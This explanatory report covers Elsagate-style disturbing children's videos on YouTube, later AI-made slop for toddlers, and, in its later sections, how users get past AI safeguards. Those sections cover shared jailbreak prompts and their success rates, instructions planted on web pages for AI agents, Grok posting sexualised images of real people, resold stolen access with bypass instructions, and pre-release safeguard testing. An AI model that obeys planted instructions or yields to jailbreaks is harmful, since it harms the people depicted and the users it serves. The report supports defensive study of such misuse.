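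Other uploaders imitated cartoons. The BBC's *The disturbing YouTube videos that are tricking children* reported that there were hundreds of these imitations, some with millions of views. In the real *Peppa Pig*, a kind dentist reassures Peppa. Bridle (2017), in *Something Is Wrong On the Internet*, described an imitation from the first page of search results in which the dentist tortures her before she turns into a series of Iron Man robots and dances.

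Some of these videos also reached YouTube Kids, an app launched in 2015 as a safer place for children. The Week's *Does ‘Elsagate’ prove YouTube is too big to control?* pointed out that no human selected or checked the app's videos in advance. The app suggested them automatically, based on shared keywords or similar audiences.

Bridle, a writer and artist, explained how this encouraged copying. When a format such as unwrapping toy eggs became popular, uploaders made thousands of versions and filled their titles with phrases that children or parents might search for. A title with four popular phrases can appear in four kinds of search, and YouTube may recommend the video after others that use the same words.

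One video's title combined "Wrong Heads", "Learn Colors", "Finger Family" and "Nursery Rhymes", and the video mixed these formats too. The Finger Family song played while heads from Disney's *Aladdin* landed on the wrong bodies, and a girl from another film cried at each mismatch. The maker had combined elements that each attracted children elsewhere, so nobody had to intend the odd result.

Professionals adapted too. Bounce Patrol, an Australian group with almost two million subscribers, used human performers and released about one video a week, but its titles were strings of the same search phrases. Bridle could not tell how much of the content came from human ideas and how much from automation.

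The Register's *Better filters won't cure this* (2017) quoted an economic explanation that children's videos were one of the few ways independent 3D animators could earn money, because young viewers accept lower standards and a studio can endlessly reuse the same character models and recorded movements.

Bridle also believed that bots made, watched and commented on a huge number of the videos, but gave no measurements. People had suspected Webs & Tiaras of buying fake views too, but its makers denied it and nobody produced evidence. If bots did inflate the view counts, some uploaders overestimated how many children had watched the formats they were copying.

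### Who made the videos

The known makers ranged from one parent to a large studio. A man named Eric told Tubefilter that Webs & Tiaras was a project among friends in Canada, not backed by a larger company. The New York Times traced another channel, Super Zeus TV, to a website registered in Ho Chi Minh City, where a man said about 100 people produced the videos. Toy Freaks, with more than 8 million subscribers, belonged to a single father who filmed his two daughters, often while they were frightened or crying. Bridle found that BABYFUN TV, which made many of the "Wrong Heads" videos, had only 170 subscribers.

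Some makers probably weren't interested in money. Common Sense Media's *What's the deal with disturbing YouTube videos* attributed many of the videos to fans of "YouTube Poop", parodies that splice clips from real shows to amuse other fans and mock children's television. Bridle agreed that trolls made some of the *Peppa Pig* imitations, but thought trolls could not account for the many videos that mechanically repeated popular formats.

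Near-identical channels are weak evidence that strangers were copying each other. In 2016 The Guardian listed Toy Monster among the channels that closely resembled Webs & Tiaras, but Tubefilter later described the two as part of one family. A Quebec news outlet then found identical videos on numerous channels that the same people apparently ran. Counting those channels as independent imitators would have overestimated the number of separate operators.

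Makers in Canada, Vietnam and China used the same characters and situations, and no one has found a common owner. Chinese uploaders copied some videos from YouTube and produced others themselves. The best explanation is that a few successful businesses each ran several channels, while unconnected makers imitated whatever was popular. The evidence doesn't show what share of the views each group received.

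More than 25,000 people joined r/ElsaGate, an online forum that collected disturbing videos. Its volunteers found videos that YouTube's moderation had missed, and journalists followed up their leads. A few members believed the videos were a form of mind control. Ada Derana's *Inside Elsagate* (2017), a reprint of an article from The Verge, quotes one who admitted having no evidence for this.

### The removals of November 2017

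Bridle's essay and a New York Times investigation brought the subject wide attention in early November 2017. Later that month, YouTube issued two sets of figures, one in Wright's *5 ways we’re toughening our approach to protect families on YouTube* and one in a statement that Montgomery reported for BuzzFeed News in *YouTube Has Deleted Hundreds Of Thousands Of Disturbing Kids' Videos*.

| Statement | Removed from the site | Advertising withdrawn |
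|---|---|---|
| 22 November | Over 50 channels and thousands of videos | 3 million videos since June, then another 500,000 |
| 27 November | Over 270 accounts and 150,000 videos | Nearly 2 million videos and over 50,000 channels |

*Lewd comments cause YouTube to pull videos of children* (2017), a report by the news agency AFP, says that YouTube deleted the 150,000 videos because viewers had left sexual comments on them, and that many of the videos were innocent. The figure is therefore not a count of Elsagate cartoons, although Montgomery's headline suggests something close to that. The advertising figures are more relevant, since YouTube said they concerned material "masquerading as family-friendly content".

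Adidas, Mars and Hewlett-Packard paused their advertising, and YouTube promised to increase the number of its moderators to 10,000. In December YouTube announced that it had begun training machine-learning systems to help with child safety.

These measures did not end the problem. A later BBC Newsround investigation, described by the security company Sophos, found videos on YouTube Kids of blood-stained clowns and of *Paw Patrol* characters screaming on a burning plane. Cluley's *YouTube isn't for kids* quotes a Wired report about a cartoon in which an escalator crushes a woman who has Minnie Mouse's head. The cartoon gained over three million views in a day and was visible even in YouTube's family-friendly restricted mode. A video that draws so many viewers on its first day can earn most of its money before a moderator sees it.

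### What researchers found a year later

Papadamou, Papasavva and colleagues (2019), in *Disturbed YouTube for Kids*, tried to measure how common disturbing videos were on the main site. They took 64 search phrases from titles posted on r/ElsaGate and collected the first 30 results for each, plus videos from 33 channels that forum members had named. For comparison, they searched for ordinary cartoons and gathered random and popular videos. They then followed YouTube's top ten recommendations from each video for up to three steps, which gave them more than 840,000 videos.

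Two of the researchers and one student from a group of 76 independently labelled each video in a sample of about 5,000. "Suitable" videos were fine for children aged one to five. "Disturbing" videos targeted those children but contained sexual hints, violence, frightening scenes or similar material. "Restricted" videos were for adults, and "irrelevant" ones were harmless but of no interest to toddlers.

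The definition of "disturbing" was broad, covering any video for toddlers that deserved at least a PG film rating, which *Frozen* has in the United States. Agreement was 0.60 among the three labellers and 0.69 between the two researchers, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers dropped the 4% of videos on which all three labellers disagreed, leaving 4,797.

Their first classifier sorted videos into the four groups and was right only 64% of the time, so they merged the labels into "appropriate" and "inappropriate". A second classifier, using the merged labels, reached 84.3%, a moderate improvement over the 71.9% that calling every video appropriate would have scored.

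The classifier used the title, tags, thumbnail image, view counts and similar details, but not the footage itself. In tests of the four-group version, using the thumbnail alone worked almost as well as using everything together. Uploaders choose their own thumbnails, so someone could try to get past the classifier by changing the thumbnail without changing the video. The researchers noted that disturbing videos usually had innocent thumbnails.

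The study produced three quite different sets of percentages.

| Measure | Elsagate-related | Other children's videos |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-labelled videos that were disturbing | 36% of 2,380 | 4.9% of 961 |
| Collected videos that the classifier marked inappropriate | 1.05% of 233,337 | 0.45% of 154,957 |
| Simulated sessions with at least one inappropriate video | 3.5% | 1.3% |

Nearly half of the hand-labelled Elsagate videos came directly from the searches and named channels. The much bigger collection consisted almost entirely of recommendations, with under 1% coming directly from those sources. Disturbing videos were therefore probably much more common among the direct results than among the recommendations, which would explain part of the gap between 36% and 1.05%.

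In each simulated session, a program entered a search phrase, picked one of the top ten results at random and then followed ten random recommendations. The 3.5% figure comes from sessions using Elsagate phrases from which the researchers had removed inappropriate words. Most of the inappropriate videos appeared in the first step. The recommendations also did not trap viewers among disturbing videos. In the Elsagate-related collection, 97% of recommendations from an inappropriate video led to one that the classifier labeled appropriate.

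Those session figures are probably too low. The classifier flagged 338 videos during the sessions, of which about 286 were truly disturbing. But when the researchers checked 300 of the 176,619 videos it had passed, about 1.6% were disturbing. At that rate, the classifier missed roughly 2,800 disturbing videos, about ten times as many as it caught. If they were spread evenly, about one session in six would have contained a disturbing video. This estimate rests on only about five videos in the sample, so the true number missed could be anywhere from about 1,000 to 6,800.

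By May 2019, 20.5% of the hand-labelled disturbing videos had disappeared, and YouTube had restricted 6.9% of the remainder to adults, leaving about 74% open to everyone. Uploaders may have deleted some of the missing videos themselves, since 9.65% of the suitable videos had also disappeared. The sample also understates how much YouTube had removed, because the researchers collected at least part of it in November 2018 and could not include videos that had already disappeared.

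Papadamou and colleagues report that the disturbing videos had been online for a mean of 942 days when they were checked. This figure doesn't measure how long YouTube takes to remove a video. The mean could be the same whether YouTube eventually removes all such videos or never removes any.

### What the study leaves open about YouTube Kids

The researchers could not collect videos from YouTube Kids because YouTube offers outsiders no tool for this. They argued that the app might contain much of the same material, since YouTube said the app excluded only age-restricted videos by default. But a video allowed in the app may never appear on a child's screen. The app's own search results and recommendations could make exposure more or less common than on the main site.

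A program that clicks at random also behaves differently from a child. A three-year-old may tap the brightest picture, watch whatever plays next or ask for the same video 20 times, and YouTube adjusts its recommendations to this history. Measuring exposure in the app would require records from real children's accounts, or from test accounts that imitate how children use it.

Press investigations prove that disturbing videos reached the YouTube Kids app, but not how often. For *From Noise to Waste, Algorithmic Overproduction in the YouTube Kids Ecosystem*, Nagy observed families using the app, and parents frequently described streams of repetitive, low-value videos. This evidence concerns tedious videos more than frightening ones, and it can't show how often either kind appears.

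### Evading a filter or following an audience?

Elsagate is a case of many people looking for ways past a filter only if the video makers were trying to evade one, and in 2016 they may have had little to evade. YouTube's specific rule on children's characters dates from June 2017, so many earlier videos exploited a gap in the rules, although some surely broke older rules on sex or violence.

The Verge described the June rule as a ban on putting such characters in inappropriate situations. In Wright's narrower account, YouTube would remove advertising from those videos, even if they were comedy. A video could therefore lose its income and stay online. The Verge reported that the rule had little effect on the genre, although YouTube withdrew advertising from 3 million videos in the following months. Makers may have uploaded replacements faster than YouTube could find them, or earned enough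 from the videos it missed.

Montgomery wrote that uploaders got past YouTube's filters by adding popular search terms such as "learn colors" to their titles. But those terms also attract children, so an uploader who had never thought about filters would use them too. Similarly, an innocent thumbnail helps a video get past a classifier, but it also reassures parents.

A change that reduces a video's views would be better evidence, such as a maker removing Elsa's name from a title to avoid the new rule and losing the viewers who search for it. Papadamou and colleagues searched for the characters by name, so their study can't show whether makers did this. The videos' average age of 942 days also implies a typical upload date of around October 2016, before the rule existed.

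Researchers found that, among Elsagate-related videos, the suitable ones had substantially more views than the disturbing ones. A creator who copied the most successful videos would often have copied a harmless one. Disturbing scenes may still have been worth making because they were cheap to produce or had less competition. Most early creators probably made what drew viewers, and evasion became more important once YouTube began to withdraw their income.

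### From superheroes to video games

Similar videos later used characters from video games. In March 2021 Wired found dozens of grotesque animations for fans of *Minecraft* and *Among Us*. YouTube displayed them on its pages for those games. In 2022 Newsweek found videos based on *Five Nights at Freddy's* and *Poppy Playtime*, horror games popular with children, that showed drugs, murder and school shootings. None of these videos had an age restriction.

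Makers seem to have switched to popular games to get around enforcement. Wired noted that the 2017 crackdown had challenged many of the more obvious ways of targeting children, and pages organised by game were a newer feature with little moderation. But children's tastes had also changed, so makers who ignored enforcement would have switched to those games too.

Wired did not consider its findings a direct repeat of Elsagate. The videos it found were not on YouTube Kids, and much of the shocking material appeared only in the thumbnails. YouTube also told Newsweek that it had not found the reported videos in the Kids app. The crackdown may therefore have protected the app better than the main site, where many young children also watch videos.

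### AI-made videos

Generative AI then greatly reduced the cost of making the videos. In July 2025, nine of the 100 fastest-growing YouTube channels showed only AI-made material, according to *AI-created videos are flooding YouTube, experts say* (Bharadia, 2025), an analysis for The Guardian. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026) describes a one-minute melodrama, with 186.5 million views, about a poor ginger cat whose partner leaves him for a rich white one. Its strong emotions and simple story were apparently enough to attract viewers, even though the white cat had an oddly drawn third leg.

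View counts can mislead here too. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) notes that some leading channels with AI material showed signs of artificially inflated growth.

Much of this material is for toddlers. Reporters from The New York Times watched popular children's channels and then scrolled through the short videos that YouTube recommended, reviewing more than 1,000 videos over several weeks. Their investigation also appeared in The Star as *How AI-generated videos are distorting your child's YouTube feed* (2026). In one 15-minute session that began after a CoComelon song, over 40% of the videos appeared to contain AI-made images. One video the reporters reviewed showed a horse with two arms and four legs hatching from an egg during "Old MacDonald Had a Farm".

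The 40% figure describes a single session and is not an average for children's viewing. Meevee's *Is AI slop taking over YouTube?* reports another figure from Kapwing, a company that sells video-editing tools, which found that more than 20% of the videos shown to brand-new users were AI slop. Kapwing benefits from attention to the subject, and what counts as "slop" depends on the counter's judgement. New accounts also have no viewing history, so the result may not apply to a family that has used YouTube for years.

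Complaints about children's videos on YouTube have changed since 2017. Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician who studies children's YouTube use, told Brookings (2026) that the videos are visually engaging but often meaningless. In April 2026 the advocacy group Fairplay wrote to Google that AI slop distorts young children's sense of reality and overwhelms their learning, according to CBC's *AI slop videos aimed at babies are ‘garbage,’ says pediatrician* (2026). Some 200 organisations supported the letter, which Fortune covered in *AI ‘slop’ is flooding YouTube Kids* (2026). Researchers have done little work so far on how short videos affect children under five, so these warnings rest mainly on what is known about how children learn.

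A filter for violence or sex will pass an alphabet lesson in which a pink elephant does gymnastics beside the letters. Nothing in the video is frightening, and the channel may call it educational. *5 Kinds of "Educational" AI Slop to Watch Out For*, by Engelbrecht, who has worked in children's media for 25 years, includes "confidently wrong" videos as one of its types. To catch videos like these, a classifier would have to judge whether they teach anything true or useful, which is much harder than recognising blood.

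YouTube's labelling rule has a similar gap. Uploaders must disclose AI in scenes that viewers could mistake for real ones, but not in animation for children. The New York Times found that uploaders often didn't disclose AI in realistic videos either.

Most of the accounts were anonymous, but one maker agreed to an interview. Syeda Jaria Hassan, a former Montessori teacher in Sargodha, Pakistan, works full-time making animated AI videos of animals and songs. When reporters asked about distracting effects, she said television and other YouTube channels had used them for years. Like many of the Elsagate makers, she was following an established format, and she saw it as legitimate children's entertainment.

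### Guides for other makers

People who want to make such videos can now learn the method from others instead of working it out from examples. Bloomberg's *YouTube Creators Find a New Consumer for AI Slop* (2025) describes Monique Hinton, who presented AI videos for babies as a business idea to more than a million followers. She asked ChatGPT for simple, repetitive lyrics and put them into a video generator, which produced a colourful animation within minutes.

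Mintz and Bozzi (2025), in *Slop for Kids*, found many similar guides while looking for the children's videos themselves. Their search for videos from 2022 to 2024 that mentioned both AI and children returned 9,277 in English and 7,624 in Portuguese. Based on keywords and tags, 676 of the English videos and 585 of the Portuguese ones appeared to be guides, which typically promised easy money.

To find the children's videos, the researchers kept those that had a minimum number of views and looked likely to be for children, then checked these by hand. This left 194 AI-made videos in English and 34 in Portuguese. The results included more guides than children's videos, but this is weak evidence about YouTube as a whole, because guides to AI normally mention AI in their descriptions while nursery rhymes often don't, and the researchers removed the least-viewed children's videos.

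The median children's video had about 2,500 views, while one Portuguese nursery rhyme had 39 million. At an assumed $1 per thousand views, the median video would earn $2.50 and the nursery rhyme $39,000. Someone who can make a video for a few cents might reasonably produce hundreds and hope for one success, but most people who try this will earn very little.

Someone who posts a guide earns money from the guide's own views and advertising, even if the method doesn't work for the people who copy it. Mintz and Bozzi did not establish whether the same channels posted both guides and children's videos. If they mostly didn't, the people making the guides may be spreading methods they have never tested at scale.

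Guides save uncoordinated creators some of the trial and error and bring in people who would not have started alone. They also make these creators easier to study, because YouTube's staff can watch the same guides, learn the recommended format and train a classifier to recognise it before thousands of copies arrive.

### Rules against mass production

YouTube responded with rules about how channels produce their videos. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* reports that YouTube updated its guidelines on 15 July 2025 to "better identify mass-produced and repetitious content". A year later, YouTube specified which kinds of bulk uploads earn no advertising money. Both rules concern income, so affected videos can often stay on the site. The rules remove the incentive for people who make such videos for advertising money, but not for channels that exist to sell guides, attract sponsors or build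 an audience to sell later.

Enforcement has often followed outside complaints. When The New York Times sent YouTube five channels as examples, YouTube removed all five from the partner programme and blocked them from YouTube Kids. It also took down three realistic AI videos that reporters had found in the Kids app. The quick response suggests that YouTube could easily judge these cases once someone pointed them out, and that its own systems had either missed them or not prioritised them.

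Channels can build large audiences before YouTube removes them. DFRLab's *AI-generated news channels spread election fraud and separatist narratives in Canada* (2025) describes political channels that gained more than five million views before YouTube suspended most of them. The 16 AI channels that YouTube later terminated had averaged about 294 million views each. Owners who lose a channel can start another, or buy an existing one and rename it, as the research on repurposed channels found.

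Stricter enforcement would catch more of these channels earlier, but it would also affect more human creators. This was already a concern in 2017. Wright gave the example of an adult dressed as a family character who might be filming at a comic convention for other adults. That December, YouTube's head of family content published an open letter, *Dear YouTube family creator community* (Ducard, 2017), assuring makers of children's videos that the company was listening to them after the changes.

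The 2026 complaints from human creators who never appear on camera had a similar cause. AI slop channels often use a synthetic voice, stock pictures and a regular upload schedule, but a careful teacher with little money might use all three. Mintz and Bozzi had to discuss many borderline videos before deciding whether AI had made them, because some makers used AI for everything and others only for a background. The same uncertainty affects automated systems, which process far more videos and have less time for each.

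Repetition is not a reliable sign of low quality, especially in videos for toddlers. Experts told The New York Times that intentional repetition can help children remember what they learn. *Daniel Tiger's Neighborhood*, whose makers work with child-development specialists, repeats songs within an episode to reinforce the lesson. A classifier that penalises repetition regardless of its purpose could therefore flag good programmes as well as bad ones.

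## What users have done to AI safeguards in service

People who make AI videos for children have to satisfy YouTube's rules, and the AI systems they use have safeguards of their own. Users test those safeguards every day, with no organiser and no set end date. Outsiders can see only part of this testing, mostly what users post publicly and what companies choose to report.

### Jailbreak prompts shared in 2023

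Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 15,140 chatbot prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets. People had shared the prompts between December 2022 and December 2023 and had marked 1,405 of them as jailbreaks.

These jailbreaks came from 803 accounts, 632 of which shared only one. Another 28 accounts kept sharing for more than 100 days and posted an average of nine each. Those 28 were about 3.5% of the accounts but supplied nearly a fifth of the collection. The most active account refined and shared 36 prompts over 250 days and quickly adapted them to newer models. Most contributors were probably amateurs, but a few behaved more like specialists.

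Shen and colleagues sorted the jailbreak prompts by similarity of wording into 131 groups, which they call "communities". Most groups were small, involving two accounts and lasting 42 days on average. The largest groups averaged 24 accounts and 208 days. The researchers suggest that people spread and vary prompts that have proved effective, while other prompts soon disappear.

Some websites made it easier for users to copy each other's prompts. On JailbreakChat, users uploaded prompts and voted on whether they worked, and the site listed those with the most net votes first, according to *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025). Users could also learn from the votes against a prompt that it had failed for others, whereas uploaders on a video site rarely learn about each other's failures.

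Some users on Discord asked each other not to post one group of prompts publicly, where the AI companies might notice. As a result, the prompts took 109 days to spread from Discord to websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. Spam methods seemed to last longer when few people used them.

Shen and colleagues found five jailbreak prompts that got answers to more than 95% of forbidden questions on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the earliest had been online for over 240 days. They tested fixed versions of the models from March 2023, so that prompt may have stopped working on the public ChatGPT long before the 240 days were up.

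An OpenAI update closed many of the gaps, but it blocked familiar wordings better than the methods behind them. On the version of ChatGPT released on 6 November 2023, 71% of the tested prompts succeeded less than 10% of the time. But the researchers raised the success rate of the most effective prompts from 47.7% to 85.7% by changing a tenth of the words.

Many of these successes were fairly harmless. The forbidden questions covered 13 subjects from OpenAI's usage policy, including legal advice and political lobbying as well as malware. GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the questions without a jailbreak and an average of 68.5% with one.

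### Public jailbreaks in 2025

Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise in *PrompTrend* with 198 prompts collected from online communities between January and May 2025. They tried each prompt in 71 altered forms on nine commercial models, and 2.0% of attempts succeeded. The rate ranged from 0.6% for GPT-4.5 to 4.1% for Claude 4 Sonnet.

Safeguards had probably improved since 2023, but the drop from 68.5% to 2.0% exaggerates the improvement. Shen and colleagues tested prompts from the 11 most widespread groups, which had survived months of selection by users. Gasmi and colleagues tested everything that passed their filters, and altering a working prompt can make it fail. The two studies also judged success differently.

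*PrompTrend* also gives much higher success rates, 11.3% for prompts it rates as low risk and 16.9% for those it rates as moderate risk. These rates come from 22,152 tests, one ninth of the 199,368 run in total, so an attempt may have been counted as successful if it worked on any of the nine models. If each model failed independently 2% of the time, at least one of the nine would fail 16.6% of the time, which is in the same range as the higher rates. If attempts were counted this way, someone willing to use any of the models would face much weaker protection than the 2.0% rate implies.

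Gasmi and colleagues took a single snapshot, so their results don't show whether prompts now stop working sooner. They rated none of the 198 as high risk and suggested that people are keeping the most serious methods private. That is plausible, but such methods could also be missing from a public collection because they are rare.

Other evidence suggests that ordinary users are not getting more sophisticated. For *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025), Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian compiled more than 2 million chatbot conversations and analysed a sample of about 104,000. Jailbreak attempts were hardly more complex than ordinary chat by measures such as vocabulary and predictability. In the one large collection with dates, users' messages stayed much the same over time, while the chatbots' replies became less toxic in June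 2023 and mostly stayed that way. The researchers attribute this drop in toxicity to model updates and dispute the idea of an escalating arms race.

Their definition of a jailbreak is crude because it counts any conversation in which software rates both the user and the chatbot as toxic. An exchange of insults would qualify, but a polite request that succeeded in getting weapon instructions would not. The averages are also a poor guide to what a few skilled people do, even though others copy their methods. Shen and colleagues found that published jailbreaks were about one and a half times as long as ordinary prompts and were longest in the three months when OpenAI released stronger versions of ChatGPT. People may put more work into the prompts they publish than into casual attempts.

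Attackers also leave instructions on web pages for AI agents to find. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) reports that such instructions worked in 5 of 800 attempts (0.6%) on closed commercial models and in 4.2% of attempts on small models. Contest entrants succeeded in about 3% of attempts on a different set of models, so the instructions on real pages may be less refined. But once a page is planted, the attacker does no extra work for each visitor. At a 0.6% success rate, 10,000 visits by AI agents would produce about 60 successes.

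### What people want from a jailbreak

Many regular chatbot users have tried to get past a refusal. In *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) surveyed 906 people in the UK who used a chatbot at least weekly in mid-2024. Of these, 231 (about a quarter) had tried to make a chatbot produce something it had refused. Since 36% of adults in the wider sample were weekly users, this implies that roughly one UK adult in eleven had tried.

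The question covered much more than attacks. One person had been writing a book with a gory scene, and another felt the chatbot had misunderstood a harmless request. Both were dealing with what they saw as false positives. Among the reasons the survey offered, 129 people chose testing the chatbot's limits, 121 chose entertainment and 120 wanted specific information. Some gave more than one reason. The survey didn't list profit as an option, so it can't show how common that motive is.

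These motives affect how long people search and what they do afterwards. Someone who wants one answer will usually stop after getting it, or switch to another service. A curious person may enjoy the search and keep going after hundreds of failures, which would make the effort unprofitable for a spammer. Curious people are also more likely to publish what they find, since they gain recognition and lose little if the company then fixes the gap. A seller has reason to keep a find secret, because publishing it brings competitors and a patch.

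Someone who finds a weakness in a safeguard for harmless reasons can still help a dangerous user if the weakness becomes public. In the AI Security Institute's tests, an expert who used a publicly known weakness got past the safeguards in minutes rather than hours.

### Grok's image editing

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, can post pictures publicly on Musk's social network X. On 29 December 2025 it gained an image feature that people quickly began using to undress others in photographs. The trend peaked on 2 January with 199,612 requests, according to Briefly's *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says* (2026).

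MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026) reported an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group. The group took a random sample of 20,000 from the more than 4.6 million images that Grok posted on X over 11 days. With the help of AI, it classified 12,995 of the sample (65%) as sexualised, and it estimated the total of 3 million by applying that share to all the images.

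CCDH also estimated that about 23,000 images sexualised children. That corresponds to only about 100 images in the sample, so, allowing for sampling error alone, the true figure could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Mistakes in judging age would add to the uncertainty.

CCDH's estimate of 3 million sexualised images from Grok counted images of people in underwear or swimwear, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*. CCDH didn't examine the requests, and Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes that the total therefore mixes altered photographs of real people with pictures made from text alone. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives another figure, at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. If only a tenth of CCDH's 3 million showed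 real people without their consent, that would still be 300,000 images.

X first put the responsibility on users, warning through its safety account in early January that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). On 9 January xAI limited the editing of existing images to paying users, which Engadget said merely turned the problem into a premium feature. On 14 January X restricted Grok's ability to undress real people.

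Users hardly needed to search for a gap. Within days of the launch, they were making huge numbers of requests in public, and Musk reposted pictures of people in bikinis, including one of himself. X had a rule against illegal content, but Grok had no adequate safeguard to enforce it. A small test team could have found the problem in an afternoon, but it led to millions of images because users copied one another.

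The position after mid-January is less clear. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported in June that explicit images were still available on Grok's platform. Users may have evaded the new restrictions, or xAI may have failed to remove older pictures. The UK's communications regulator, Ofcom (2026), opened an investigation in January and was still publishing updates on it in October.

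### Characters and likenesses in Sora 2

OpenAI released its video generator Sora 2, along with a social app for sharing the results, on 30 September 2025. Videos of well-known cartoon characters soon filled the app. OpenAI had initially required copyright owners to opt out if they didn't want their characters to appear. On 3 October its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised copyright owners more detailed control, closer to the opt-in system that already applied to the likenesses of living people.

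Users who made these videos were mostly doing what the product allowed. The policy was at fault, at least from the copyright owners' point of view, and a better classifier would not have helped until OpenAI changed the rules on what to block.

Similarly, the opt-in system for likenesses did not cover historical figures. After users made disrespectful videos of Martin Luther King Jr., OpenAI paused depictions of him in mid-October at his estate's request. The actor Bryan Cranston's likeness and voice also appeared without his consent, although OpenAI's policy required it. The safeguard failed in his case, and OpenAI said it had strengthened its protections. It is harder to tell whether users had deliberately searched for a way past them, since typing a famous name is an obvious thing to try.

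### One searcher, many buyers

Some people sell access to AI models along with ways around their safeguards. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a group it calls Storm-2139. Members got into AI services using customers' login details that had been exposed online. They then altered what the services could do and resold access with instructions for making forbidden content, including sexual images of celebrities.

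Microsoft divides the network into creators who wrote the tools, providers who adapted and supplied them, and users. Providers often sold different levels of service at different prices. Microsoft discovered the scheme in July 2024, and there were signs the group had also targeted other AI companies, according to teiss' *Microsoft sues cybercriminals for breaching Azure OpenAI platform*. In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people and obtained a court order to seize a website central to the operation. In February 2025 it named four of the alleged developers, who lived in Iran, the UK, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

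Resale makes a search worthwhile even if no single buyer would pay for it. Suppose that finding a working method takes $5,000 worth of labour, and that each user would pay at most $10 for the result. A seller with 3,500 customers at that price would take in $35,000, enough to pay for seven searches. If the AI company blocks the method after a month, the seller can afford to look for another.

The figure of 3,500 comes from an email that Microsoft's lawyers received after the lawsuit. The email alleged that one of the group's servers had more than that many users. This is weak evidence because suspected members were sending the lawyers messages blaming each other. But even a few hundred buyers would make the search profitable in this example.

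Stolen accounts also weaken bans as a deterrent. When the AI company closes a stolen account, the legitimate customer's service is disrupted and they may be left with the bill, while someone who bought access to the account loses at most a subscription. Many buyers sharing an account may also look like one busy user to the company, which makes it harder to tell who asked for what.

A seller can still be a weak point, much as a shared bank was for spammers, because closing one server cuts off all its customers at once. Microsoft said that seizing the website had effectively disrupted the group, and that members began accusing each other. Microsoft gave no figures for misuse before and after, so it is unclear how many customers found another seller.

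Many people buy resold access for ordinary reasons. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial sellers who misrepresent which models they provide, attributes demand to high prices and to AI companies' restrictions on certain countries, which affect students and researchers. Resale breaks the companies' terms, but a buyer may not want anything the safeguards forbid. These customers help keep sellers in business and make harmful buyers harder to identify.

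In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. It attributed the rise to attackers combining widely available hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). An API lets other software use a model.

The NCSC did not say how much of the rise came from resold access. Attackers who run an open model themselves don't need a seller, and no AI company can ban them. Resale and open models both make attempts cheaper, which should bring in more attackers. The NCSC said the weaknesses attackers exploited were not new and that standard security practices could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

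### What companies detect and ban

AI companies can see misuse that never appears on a public forum. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The law firm Mishcon de Reya summarised the findings in *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). The banned users had asked for help with every stage of an attack, from gathering information to causing the final damage. The most common use, found in 67.3% of the accounts (about 560), was making tools such as malware.

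These percentages describe the misuse that Anthropic detected. A request for malware stands out, while a request for a list of a company's employees could come from a salesperson. If 1,000 criminal accounts made each kind of request, and Anthropic detected half of those seeking malware but only 5% of those seeking employee lists, it would ban 500 accounts for the first and 50 for the second. Malware requests would then look ten times as common in its report, even though the two were equally common.

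Nobody can work out total misuse from the detected cases alone. The number of people involved is also unclear, since one reseller's account may serve hundreds. A ban doesn't show whether the user defeated a safeguard, because an account can be banned for requests the model refused.

### Misuse that leaves no public trace

The most severe misuse may involve very few people. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon has no reason to post a working method, join a voting site or sell access to strangers. Public collections of such methods would miss that person, and one person's misuse would hardly change the total.

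The number of successes is also a poor measure here, since one could be enough. People watching Reddit or Discord would see no sign of it. The AI company might, but only if its monitoring flagged the conversation, and a method that gets past the safeguard may also get past the monitoring.

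## How to test an AI safeguard before release

Public evidence reveals little about the most serious misuse, so developers have to learn what they can from tests before release. A small test can help if it measures how much effort it takes to break the safeguard, because the developer can then estimate what many more people would achieve.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes such a procedure in detail. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In this one, a hypothetical developer wants to show that the help its AI assistant gives novices adds less than a fixed amount of expected harm a year. Novices here are people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend.

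### From testers' hours to an estimate of harm

Specialists first write a set of harmful requests covering each stage of a route to harm, in about the proportions a real attacker would need. The team that builds the safeguards doesn't see these requests, since it could otherwise train the safeguards to refuse them and little else. The developer can substitute milder requests for those too dangerous to show to testers, if it trained the safeguards equally thoroughly on both kinds.

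Testers then try to get the requests answered. They can word the requests however they like, take them in any order, and use the internet, other AI models and a cash budget. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model without safeguards). Each tester's progress is plotted as a curve of requests answered against hours spent. One tester's curve may stay flat for 40 hours, while another's stays flat for 30 and then rises sharply because they found a universal jailbreak.

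Real account bans would keep interrupting the testers, so the developer tests bans separately. Testers keep their accounts but are told when they would have lost one, and the developer adds the time it would take to replace it. A second team measures that time by trying to get new accounts despite identity checks. For example, if a tester works for 40 hours and would have lost six accounts that take 10 hours each to replace, the total is 100 hours. Specialists adjust the figure for illegal methods that testers can't use.

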